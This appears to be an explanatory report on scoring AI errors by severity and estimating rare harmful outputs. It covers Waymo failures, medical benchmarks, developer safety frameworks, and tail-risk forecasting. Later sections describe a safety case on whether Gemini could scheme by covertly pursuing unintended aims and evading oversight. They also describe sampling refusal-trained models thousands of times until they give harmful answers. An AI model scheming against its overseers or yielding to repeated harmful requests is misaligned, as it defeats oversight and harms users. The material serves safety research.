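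Testers who checked only the fault that Waymo described in its recall would have missed the January failure. To test for the recall fault, they need to put the taxi where it might seem to be in the bus's way. To reproduce the January failure, they need fault injection, in which a simulated remote assistant gives the wrong answer while the bus's lights are flashing. A third test would have the taxi come out of a side street, as in Atlanta. An analyst using STPA could identify all three tests by starting from the dangerous command, "drive on while the stop arm is out", and looking for every reason the taxi might give it. An automated search could find the January failure only if its simulator included the remote assistant.

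It is hard to say how dangerous the taxis are around school buses compared with human drivers. Austin's school district had recorded 23 violations by the taxis as of late January, Blad reports. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, who said that the taxis met thousands of school buses a week and did better than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. Because there are vastly more human drivers, a fair comparison would require the number of stopped buses that each group met. Without those numbers, the violations show that the failure exists but not how common it is.

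In November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the investigation covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the violations occurred after Waymo said the update was complete.

Some failures appear only when many cars meet the same situation at once. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo's taxis froze and blocked other traffic during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 because the traffic lights were out. A simulator that tests one taxi at a time would not show a whole fleet stopping together, and a single car waiting at a dark junction might look safe.

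When a company finds a dangerous failure it can't yet explain, it can keep its cars out of the situation. In 2026, after problems around construction zones, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes, and began to resume it on 25 June, nine days after it started updating the software, according to the NHTSA recall report. But Waymo refused when Austin's school district asked it to stop operating during the hours when children were using school buses. Stopping at those times would have meant its cars almost never met the dangerous case, however likely the software was to fail.

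## How can the errors of an AI system be scored by the harm they do?

Waymo's crash records separate minor injuries from deaths, but tests of AI systems that answer questions often give only one figure, accuracy, the share of correct answers. A wrong answer about the colour of an infusion pump's alarm light lowers a system's accuracy as much as a wrong answer about a lethal dose. Researchers have begun to weight errors by the harm they could do, and much of this work is in medicine.

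### Two models with the same error rate

Suppose a hospital wants a *large language model*, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer nurses' questions about its pumps. It tests two models on the same 1,000 questions. A wrong answer could do mild harm on 700 of them, moderate harm on 200 and severe harm on 100. Both models get 50 wrong, so both have an error rate of 5%, but they get different questions wrong:

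| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's errors | 42 | 0 | 8 |
| Model B's errors | 30 | 20 | 0 |

To calculate a *severity-weighted error rate*, the hospital gives each question *i* a weight *wᵢ* for the harm a wrong answer could do. It sets *eᵢ* to 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right:

**E = Σᵢ wᵢeᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ**

With equal weights, this is the ordinary error rate. With weights of 1, 8 and 24 for mild, moderate and severe, Model A's rate is (42 × 1 + 8 × 24) / (700 × 1 + 200 × 8 + 100 × 24), or 234/4,700, which is 5.0%. Other weights give other results:

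| Weights (mild, moderate, severe) | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | Tie |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.7% | 5.0% | A |
| 1, 8, 24 | 5.0% | 4.0% | B |
| 1, 10, 20 | 4.3% | 4.9% | A |

All three unequal schemes treat severe errors as the worst, but they do not all rank the same model higher. Model A makes 8 more severe errors and 12 more mild ones than model B, but 20 fewer moderate ones. Whether A is better depends on how much worse a severe error is than a moderate one.

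The weighted rate can also be falsely reassuring. Model A makes all the severe errors, but with weights of 1, 8 and 24 its rate is the same 5.0% as before, because heavier weights also raise the total its errors are divided by. To estimate harm, the hospital can divide the weighted errors by the number of questions, which gives 0.234 units per question for A and 0.190 for B. These figures match the expected loss in use only if nurses ask the questions in the same proportions as the test and every wrong answer leads to the harm in its label.

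Real models with similar accuracy can also differ in this way. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) put 10,000 queries to 21 models and scored the severity of each error from 0 to 4. For each model, Wang measured how quickly errors became rarer as they became more severe, much as seismologists do for earthquakes. Differences in error rate left 64.5% of the variation between models on this measure unexplained. This result comes from one independent researcher and a fairly small number of models.

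### NOHARM: what a model recommends and what it leaves out

A medical benchmark called NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) also counts the harm of saying too little. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built it from questions that primary care physicians at Stanford Health Care had sent to specialists about real patients. They chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and altered details to hide the patients' identities.

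Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. After merging duplicates and checking the rest, Wu and colleagues had 4,249 actions. Three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each action from 1 to 9, giving 12,747 ratings in total. At least two of the three were specialists.

A physician should take an action rated 7 to 9, so leaving it out is a harm of *omission*. A physician should avoid an action rated 1 to 3, so recommending it is a harm of *commission*. The harm is severe for ratings of 1 or 9, moderate for 2 or 8, and mild for 3 or 7. Wu and colleagues count an error as severe only if all three physicians agreed it was, and otherwise move it down a tier.

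The mid-2026 version weights mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. The score combines weighted *recall*, the share of the right actions that the model recommended, and weighted *precision*, the share of its recommendations that were right. Suppose a case has three right actions, with weights of 24, 8 and 1, and a model recommends only the second and third, plus a harmful action with a weight of 8. It found two of the three right actions, but its recall is only 9/33, or 27%. Its precision is 9/17, or 53%. The final score is 36%, the harmonic mean of the two, which is an average that stays close to the lower figure.

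Wu and colleagues chose these weights to give a stable ranking, not by asking how many mild harms are as bad as one severe harm. They ranked the models with many sets of weights, looked for a region where a small change in the weights hardly affected the ranking, and took the lowest weights for which the rankings from neighbouring sets had a correlation of 0.95. This makes the ranking less arbitrary, but it isn't evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. The rankings may stabilise only because severe errors already dominate the total, so weighting them more heavily changes little. The check also compares only neighbouring weights, so very different weights could still produce another order.

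The first version, from December 2025, covered 31 models. The worst model risked severe harm in 22.2% of cases. Omissions, such as failing to order a critical test, made up 76.6% of the severe errors. A test that checked only whether each statement in an answer was true would have missed them. The best model scored 9.7 points higher on safety than ten internal medicine physicians who answered 30 of the cases without AI.

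That version included a control that recommended only reassurance. Whether the two weakest models were worse than no advice depends on whether one counts errors or patients. Those models made about 40 severe errors each across the 100 cases, while the control made 29. But models sometimes made several severe errors in one case, so no model put more than about 22 patients at risk of severe harm, compared with about 29 for the control.

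The 2026 version adds ten altered copies of each case, for 1,100 tasks in all. Models risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for a control that did nothing. Wu and colleagues warn against reading such figures as rates of injury in real clinics. The grader is a language model and can count an action as omitted if the answer only implies it.

### The worst of several answers

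A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so its average score can hide an occasional terrible answer. OpenAI's benchmark HealthBench (2025) includes a measure of a model's worst answers, called *worst at k*. Testers collect *k* answers to each question, keep the lowest score, and average those scores over all the questions.

Suppose one model scores 0.60 on every answer. Another scores 0.65 nine times out of ten and 0.15 the rest of the time, so its average is also 0.60. In a set of ten answers, the second model has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of giving at least one that scores 0.15. Its worst score in a set of ten averages about 0.32, while the first model's is still 0.60.

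HealthBench consists of 5,000 health conversations, with scoring criteria from 262 physicians in 60 countries. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that leading models had doubled their average scores within a year, but that their worst-case performance was still a third lower than the average and their handling of emergencies was unreliable.

The gap between a model's average and worst scores measures inconsistency, not severity. A model that gives the same fatal advice every time has no gap. NOHARM's weights would penalise that model, but an average over NOHARM's cases could hide an answer that is dangerous one time in ten. Testers can use both methods together. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, weighted 2,069 clinical questions from 1 to 5 by severity and also measured the worst of ten answers. The six models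 they tested did 13.3% worse in high-risk scenarios. Medlinker's medical model came first, though several of the researchers worked for the company.

Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* describes research led by Mount Sinai and published in September 2026, in which models received unsafe clinical instructions. In 80.4% of the groups of ten identical runs, the model gave the same type of response every time. In some of the other groups, it switched between safe and potentially harmful choices.

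A model can also be consistent and still give poor answers. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) scored models on 238 medical conversations with several questions each. GPT-4o had the highest consistency score of the four models, but its worst answer in a conversation averaged 34 out of 100, compared with 39 for the less consistent GPT-5. Ranking models by their worst answers would protect patients better than ranking them by consistency.

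### When the weights change little

Weighting can also leave an error rate almost unchanged. In a November 2026 master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, Yingyan He used 150 questions about UK building regulations and gave a weight of 3 to questions about life safety, 2 to questions about compliance and 1 to general questions.

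The thesis compares the weighted and ordinary error rates over 97 runs of a question-answering system under different conditions. On average, the weighted rate was higher by 0.005, or about 4% of the error rate. For 95 of the runs, it gives a 95% interval for the difference. The interval included zero in 87 of these runs and was entirely above zero in the other eight, so most showed no clear concentration of errors on life-safety questions.

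The weights could change the error rate only slightly. They add up to 386, an average of 2.57 per question, so even a system that made mistakes only on life-safety questions, which have the top weight of 3, would have a weighted error rate just 3/2.57 = 1.17 times its unweighted one. This matches the maximum change of about 17% that the thesis reports. The total also implies that at least 86 of the 150 questions had the top weight. Weighting can't separate dangerous errors from the rest if most of the questions are about dangerous matters, and it also has little effect if a system is equally error-prone on every kind of question.

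The weights given to errors can affect how much work a hospital should hand over to a model even when they hardly affect which method is best. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, calculates how much of the workload a model could take on while keeping its weighted error rate at or below 20%. Changing the weights from equal to 1, 3 and 9 hardly affected which method came first, but on one set of images it roughly halved the amount of work that any method could take on.

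### Spending more computation where failure costs more

Severity can also determine how much computation an AI system uses on a task. A company can let a model make several attempts, or pass the task to a more capable and expensive system, but it may not be able to afford this for every task. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (He, Wen and colleagues, June 2026) studies which tasks should get the extra computation.

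They used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, and labelled each by what would happen if a company deployed a wrong solution:

- 0 for cosmetic failures, such as an error in documentation (60 tasks);
- 1 for contained failures, such as a crash in an unusual case (196 tasks);
- 2 for failures such as silent data corruption or a security bypass (44 tasks).

A language model assigned these labels after seeing the correct fix. Its labels agreed only moderately with those of human judges, but the maintainers' past decisions gave them some support. The maintainers had added the fix to older versions of their software for 8% of the tasks labelled 0, 21% of those labelled 1 and 42% of those labelled 2.

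The best use of extra computation goes to the tasks with the highest

**w × Δ**

where *w* is the consequence of failure and Δ is how much the extra computation raises the chance of success. Testers of the infusion pump could value a test in much the same way, by multiplying a fault's expected loss by the chance of revealing it. He and colleagues couldn't predict Δ from a problem's description, but a small language model could predict *w* fairly well. It identified 39 of the 44 high-consequence tasks and rated none of them 0.

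They then compared ways of choosing which quarter of the tasks to send to the four best of 16 AI systems. The remaining tasks went to the four weakest. The loss in the table is the sum of the labels of the unsolved tasks, so a high-consequence failure adds 2 and a cosmetic one adds 0.

| Tasks that got the better systems | High-consequence tasks solved | All tasks solved | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
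| The hardest, judged by actual results | 6.8% | 5.4% | 268 |
| A random quarter | 19.4% | 18.0% | 231 |
| The hardest, as predicted | 29.0% | 18.1% | 224 |
| Highest predicted consequence | 51.1% | 18.4% | 210 |
| Highest consequence × actual gain | 50.6% | 27.4% | 186 |

Choosing by predicted consequence led to about 14 more high-consequence tasks being solved than choosing at random, and about 13 fewer of the others. He and colleagues report a 21.8% reduction in loss, but they compare it with the method in the first row, which did worse than chance because even the best systems couldn't solve many of the hardest tasks. Compared with random choice, the reduction was about 9%.

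They got a similar result with one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made eight attempts at the chosen tasks and one at the rest. They counted a task as solved if any attempt passed its tests. A company without such tests would also have to work out which attempt was right.

The last row of the table uses the actual gain, which nobody knows in advance. Adding it cut the loss by another 24 units but solved no more of the high-consequence tasks. A team that tracked only the loss could therefore believe it was preventing more of the worst failures when it was preventing more of the milder ones.

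He and his colleagues also found cases where choosing by consequence didn't help. In one set of database questions, nearly all failures were equally harmful. In a set of financial questions, extra computation made little difference. In mathematics problems, extra computation helped most on the harder ones, so choosing by difficulty worked better until the worst errors were about 30 times as harmful as the mildest.

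### Who sets the weights

Scoring errors by harm requires sorting them into tiers and deciding how much each tier counts, and different people can do the two steps. In NOHARM, physicians sorted the errors into tiers and the benchmark's designers set the weights. The physicians rated only medical harm to the patient, so a hospital that also cared about the cost of needless scans would want different weights.

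Researchers increasingly use language models to judge severity because people are slow and expensive, but the models may weigh errors differently from people. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people's ratings of errors about colour and errors about age differed by about 20 points, while GPT-4o's differed by only two. Among simpler automatic scores, one common measure of similarity in meaning responds weakly to small errors such as a changed figure, according to *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026), a paper on text recognition. Such a measure could rate "50 millilitres an hour" as a good match for "5.0 millilitres an hour".

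One safeguard is to try several plausible sets of weights and publish all the results. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), a test of AI voice systems that handle calls, weights life safety at 10, fraud or financial loss at 5, and ordinary service problems at 1. The middle of its ranking changed order when errors were counted differently, so small differences there should matter little to a buyer.

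### Can harms be added up?

Adding weighted harms assumes that enough small harms equal a large one. With NOHARM's weights, 24 mild harms count as much as one severe harm. Someone may accept that 24 rashes are as bad as one hospital stay but not that they are as bad as one death. Labels such as 0, 1 and 2 are even harder to defend as quantities, because they have the same weakness as the 1-to-10 scores that engineers multiply together.

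A hospital that won't accept a severe error in exchange for fewer lesser ones could rank models by severe errors alone and use the lesser errors to break ties. It would then prefer a model with one fewer severe error even if that model made 500 more moderate ones. Severe errors are also rare enough that a difference of one or two may be due to chance. In NOHARM's first version, the six models with the fewest severe errors were statistically indistinguishable.

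Publishing the number of errors in each tier alongside any weighted total is better than publishing the total alone. Readers can then apply their own weights and see when progress in one tier hides a setback in another. For example, if moderate errors have a weight of 8 and severe errors a weight of 24, an update that removes 30 moderate errors and adds five severe ones lowers the total by 120. Developers of general-purpose AI models set separate thresholds for the most extreme harms instead of including those harms in an average.

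A count of severe errors should be paired with a count of false alarms, because a model can avoid missing emergencies by treating every case as one. Cortico (2026), a healthcare technology company, announced a benchmark of 250 simulated patients on which GPT-5.2 had the best safety score but unnecessarily escalated 71% of routine cases and still missed five of 156 urgent ones. Some systems often make both errors. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Health Is Staggeringly Bad at Recognizing Life-Threatening Medical Emergencies* reports a study in which OpenAI's health chatbot gave insufficiently urgent advice in more than half of emergencies and sent 64% of people who didn't need immediate care to the emergency room.

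A small test cannot rule out severe errors, even if it finds none. A model that makes no severe errors in 100 independent cases could still make them in up to about 3% of such cases, at 95% confidence. Altered copies of a case add less evidence than new cases would, because results on versions of the same case are correlated. In NOHARM, this correlation is between 0.5 and 0.85. By the usual formula for grouped data, its 1,100 tasks provide only about as much evidence as 120 to 180 independent ones, so a model that makes no severe errors on them could still make such errors in roughly 2% of cases.

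## How is the principle applied to general-purpose AI models?

People use a general-purpose AI model for many unrelated tasks, such as drafting letters, writing software and asking about symptoms. Its developer can't grade it the way engineers grade an infusion pump's dose control, because the worst possible harm depends on the use. The same model may suggest a recipe to one user and send commands to a hospital's computers for another. Developers have therefore tended to rank dangers instead of components, naming a few kinds of disaster and testing whether the model could contribute to them. They also need evidence about very rare answers, because popular models handle so many requests that rare answers occur every day.

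### A billion requests a day

Suppose a model receives a billion requests a day and gives a dangerous answer to one in ten million, or about 100 a day. Before release, a team that ran 10,000 tests drawn from ordinary use would have had a 0.1% chance of seeing even one dangerous answer.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, something that happens once in a million messages happens more than 2,500 times a day.

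By the formula for failure-free tests, 46 million requests without a dangerous answer would support a claim, at 99% confidence, that the rate of dangerous answers is below one in ten million. A service with a billion requests a day receives that many requests in 66 minutes. But this evidence is available only after release, and somebody has to notice every dangerous answer. An automatic checker that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would produce 4,600 false alarms in 46 million requests.

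The claim would also hold only for that hour's pattern of use. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that no finite set of tests can establish a failure probability for a general-purpose system, because the possible inputs and outputs are effectively unlimited. An operational profile for such a model would be out of date as soon as people found a new use for it.

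### Users who search for the rare input

Some users of AI models try to get harmful answers and share what works, whereas nurses don't try to make an infusion pump overdose their patients. Suppose a model receives a billion requests a day, one of them is a certain odd request, and the model answers that request harmfully half the time. That produces one harmful answer every two days. If somebody posts the request online and 20,000 people try it the next day, the model gives about 10,000 harmful answers. The failure probability is still one half, but the usage frequency has risen 20,000-fold, and nobody could have predicted that rise from records of past use.

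Hostile users can also repeat a request. Because a language model's answers vary, it can refuse 9,999 times and comply once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests, with no special tricks, to five fairly small models whose makers had trained them to refuse. They collected each model's most likely answer to each request, then 10,000 randomly sampled answers. The table gives the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

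| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another AI model judged the answers, and its mistakes could inflate the last column. If it mislabeled one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, about 63% of requests would appear to get a harmful answer from those errors alone. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge made this mistake less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

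Small changes in wording can also change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had an AI model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request to Phi-4, about belittling someone because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was five in a trillion. For the worst of the 25 rewordings, it was 1.5 in 1,000. The smaller number is too low to check by direct sampling, but a tester who tried only the original wording would have badly underestimated the risk.

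### One model, many copies

A thousand copies of a model share the same weaknesses, whereas a thousand nurses make different mistakes and often catch each other's. Because the copies' answers are partly random, they won't all fail on the same request at the same time, but each has the same chance of failing on it. A second copy that checks the first one's work may overlook the same error, much as separately written programs failed on the same difficult inputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

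*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives these shared failures as one reason not to compare AI systems too closely with human employees. AI systems also work faster and can produce more than people have time to review. Shared faults have already caused widespread failures in ordinary software, as when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024.

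As with the pump's software, testers should count the harm from a fault across all copies of the model. A wrong answer about a drug could reach patients at thousands of clinics before anyone corrects it.

### Which dangers developers put first

Developers' safety frameworks start from severity. In the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracked a danger closely if the harm was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself met these criteria. A model reached the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones.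 OpenAI required safeguards before release for a High model, and during development for a Critical one.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar structure. Its third version, from September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, for AI that speeds up AI research, and for misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The company sets lower alert thresholds to warn that a model is approaching one of these levels.

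Both schemes give some weight to likelihood as well as severity. OpenAI's requirement that a harm be plausible serves the same purpose as the nuclear regulators' judgement that an accident was "credible". Within the listed dangers, though, developers mainly ask whether a model could do something and seldom how often it would. Like the medical-device rule that engineers should assume software will fail, this approach has the advantage that developers can answer the question before release.

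The definitions of severe harm vary widely:

| Source | What counts as severe or catastrophic |
|---|---|
| US military standard (2012) | One death, or a loss of $10 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, as Barrett and colleagues summarise it | More than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| Barrett and colleagues | 100 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties, or losses above $1 billion, in one incident |
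| OpenAI (2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Harm on a scale that significantly affects humanity, with no exact threshold |

A chatbot that caused one death would therefore belong in the military's top category but fall far below OpenAI's threshold.

Google DeepMind's definition of severe harm, from an April 2025 paper on AI safety that Barrett and colleagues quote, unusually excludes "any harm that happens regularly". Its example is a self-driving car crash, which doesn't count because human drivers regularly have fatal crashes. The paper counts the permanent destruction of humanity as clearly severe and leaves society to decide where the rest of the boundary lies.

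Google DeepMind's definition makes severity depend on frequency, which hazard analysts keep separate. A kind of failure could stop being severe by becoming common. Suppose an AI system caused one death a day in separate incidents. It would kill 365 people in a year, but the definition would exclude those deaths as a regular harm, and a threshold of 100 deaths in one incident would exclude them too. The paper may use the definition only to limit its subject, and a paper about unprecedented disasters needs some limit. A company that used the same definition to decide what to test before release would need another process for regular harms.

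Navaie instead proposes that the more severe and irreversible the harm would be if a safety claim were false, the stronger the evidence for the claim should be. He borrows this idea from aviation, but not its limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. He thinks such a number would mean little for AI, because developers have no long accident record, no settled list of ways a model can fail, and no stable pattern of use.

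### A safety case without a criticality analysis

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model can't cause severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. Google DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need to be as good as the best humans at evading oversight and have a basic understanding of its own situation. The company tested for both abilities and concluded that the model didn't have the abilities it would need.

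Barrett and colleagues reviewed this safety case in April 2026. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They looked for an analysis of criticality, which would show whether the rigour of the evidence matched the danger, and found none. The safety case also had no definition of severe harm, no target for risk reduction, and no estimate of the remaining risk.

They then made their own assessment of criticality from severity, exposure and controllability, the three factors that car makers rate. Severity was high because the safety case was about severe harm. Exposure could be high if "internal deployment" meant all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and makes software that billions of people use. Controllability was uncertain because the model might get around human oversight. They concluded that criticality was high and that the evidence was not strong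 enough for that level. Google DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use.

The reviewers also challenged the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, though nobody had tried to hide the fault. That loss is below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, but the CrowdStrike failure, which cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, exceeds it. In both cases, one change reached a critical system and the ordinary checks failed to stop it. Barrett and colleagues concluded that unreliability could cause severe harm without any misalignment.

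The reviewers worked mainly from public documents, so Google DeepMind may have a criticality analysis that it didn't publish. They also couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research, which wouldn't need all the documents that a deployment decision does. They praised the company for publishing the argument and attributed the gaps to the state of the whole field.

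Outside checks of this kind seem to be rare. Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment and found that none cited an independent check of its main claim, and only four reported worst-case results or results from deliberate attacks. This was a pilot study in which he coded the papers alone, and the sample was so small that the true share reporting such results could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

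### Estimating answers too rare to see

Developers who want to know how often a model gives a dangerous answer need methods that work with far fewer tests than the model will receive requests. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simplified version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed eight kinds of random text to three very small language models and asked how often each model's most likely next word would be a particular rare one. They ran the models 4.3 billion times on each kind of text to find words with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then tried to estimate those probabilities from only 65,536 runs.

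One approach was to search for inputs that produced the word, then correct the estimate for having searched, as in importance sampling. The other used the numbers inside the model. Wu and Hilton recorded these for ordinary inputs, split each record into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. From 65,536 records they could get over four billion artificial ones and count how many would have produced the rare word. Both approaches did better than random testing, and searching generally did better than the other approach. But a search that finds no example gives an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton kept working on the other approach partly because it doesn't depend on finding an example.

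The best method depends on which kind of error is worse. In Wu and Hilton's scoring, the penalty for an estimate depends on *r*, the true probability divided by the estimate:

**penalty = r − ln(r) − 1**

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7, while one ten times too high gets 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) made this imbalance adjustable and tested a new method on the same kind of problem. The method estimates the chance of a rare event through a series of more common steps, as one might estimate a one-in-a-million chance from six one-in-ten steps. When errors in both directions were penalized about equally, the new method beat Wu and Hilton's method of recombining records on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily,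 the older method could score better because it tends to estimate too high. A developer checking for a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer it for that reason, even though it is less accurate.

### From 900 requests to 90,000

In real deployments, the most dangerous request may not be in the test set. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how dangerous that request would be. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. For each test request, they measured *p*, the chance that the model gives a harmful answer. They found that each time the number of requests increases tenfold, −ln(*p*) for the request with the highest *p* tends to shrink by a constant proportion.

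The table shows the forecast for an invented model. The first two rows are test results and the last two are predictions. Between the first two rows, −ln(*p*) falls by a quarter, so the forecast lowers it by a quarter again in each of the last two.

| Number of requests | −ln(*p*) for the worst request | Chance that it gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1 in 1,000 |
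| 10,000 | 5.18 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 1 in 49 |

Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the most dangerous among 10,000 to 90,000, fitting the trend to the ten most dangerous requests in each test set.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when predicting the worst of 90,000 requests from 900. The rest could be far off, and the average error over all the settings was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test results. The new method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

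In most of these tests, "harmful answer" meant one particular sentence, because calculating its probability takes little computation. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated harm. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any request would have more than a 50% chance of getting a harmful answer.

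A model can also be dangerous when no single request is especially likely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 requests has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing one, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk separately, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average when they used 1,000 test requests.

The largest deployment Jones and colleagues simulated had 500,000 requests, which a popular model receives in minutes. They expected the trend to continue to billions of requests but didn't have the resources to check. They also drew the test requests and the simulated deployment requests from the same source. Hostile users change their requests when the first ones fail, and Jones and colleagues didn't test how this affects the forecasts.

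### Cheaper estimates for a single request

Jones and colleagues' method needs the chance of a harmful answer to each request, and measuring that directly means asking thousands of times. To reduce the number of answers needed, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal numbers to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, sampled from that version, and reweighted the results to fit the original. Their estimates matched those from plain repeated sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate a chance of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including even one harmful answer.

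They also used the results to predict the worst case among held-back requests, and the predictions were good. This was a fairly easy test, however, because they had divided 7,725 rewordings at random, so most held-back requests were rewordings of ones already in the test set. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

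Liu and colleagues' October 2026 method does not need an unsafe version of the model. It starts many answers at once, pauses them partway through, and sorts them by how likely they look to end badly. Suppose 98 of 100 unfinished answers look harmless and two look worrying. Each starts with a weight of 0.01. The method then generates 50 continuations from each group. The harmless-looking continuations share a weight of 0.98, and the worrying ones share 0.02, or 0.0004 each. If five of the worrying continuations turn out harmful and none of the others do, the estimated rate of harmful answers is 5 × 0.0004, or one in 500.

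Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average even if the sorting is poor, though poor sorting makes individual estimates less reliable. The answers all come from the original model, so testers can reuse them if they change their definition of harm. Like Angell and colleagues' method, Liu and colleagues' method estimates the risk of a given request, so a developer still has to find out how often people send such requests.

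### Counting people in crisis

Developers can learn how often people send certain requests by sampling real traffic. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a typical week about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages meant roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and that small changes in method could change the numbers considerably.

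The percentages are even smaller for messages. About 0.05% contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and about 0.01% showed signs of psychosis or mania. A tester who drew 10,000 messages at random would expect about five of the first kind and one of the second. Collecting 1,000 of the first kind would take about 2 million messages, and collecting 1,000 of the second would take about 10 million.

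OpenAI therefore also ran targeted tests on conversations it had chosen for their difficulty. The table shows the share of answers that met its standards before and after an update to its GPT-5 model. The last two columns show the reduction in answers that didn't meet them, as calculated from the targeted tests and as estimated by OpenAI from real traffic.

| Topic | Before | After | Reduction in targeted tests | Reduction in traffic |
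|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |

The two methods roughly agree for suicide and self-harm, but for psychosis and mania the targeted tests suggest a much larger improvement than the traffic does. The update may have helped most with the kinds of difficult conversation that OpenAI put in its test set, which are less common in real use.

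Neither method could replace the other. Multiplying the 9% failure rate on suicide and self-harm by the number of such messages wouldn't give a sound estimate of bad answers per day, because the test conversations were unusually hard. The traffic samples reflect real use but depend on a detector to find the relevant conversations. If the detector misses people who describe their distress indirectly, the results won't include the model's answers to them, and the model may serve those people worst. Judgments of the answers are also uncertain, since the psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed them agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

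When users report a bad answer that neither method caught, testers can add similar conversations to the targeted set.

### R-BED: effort by consequence

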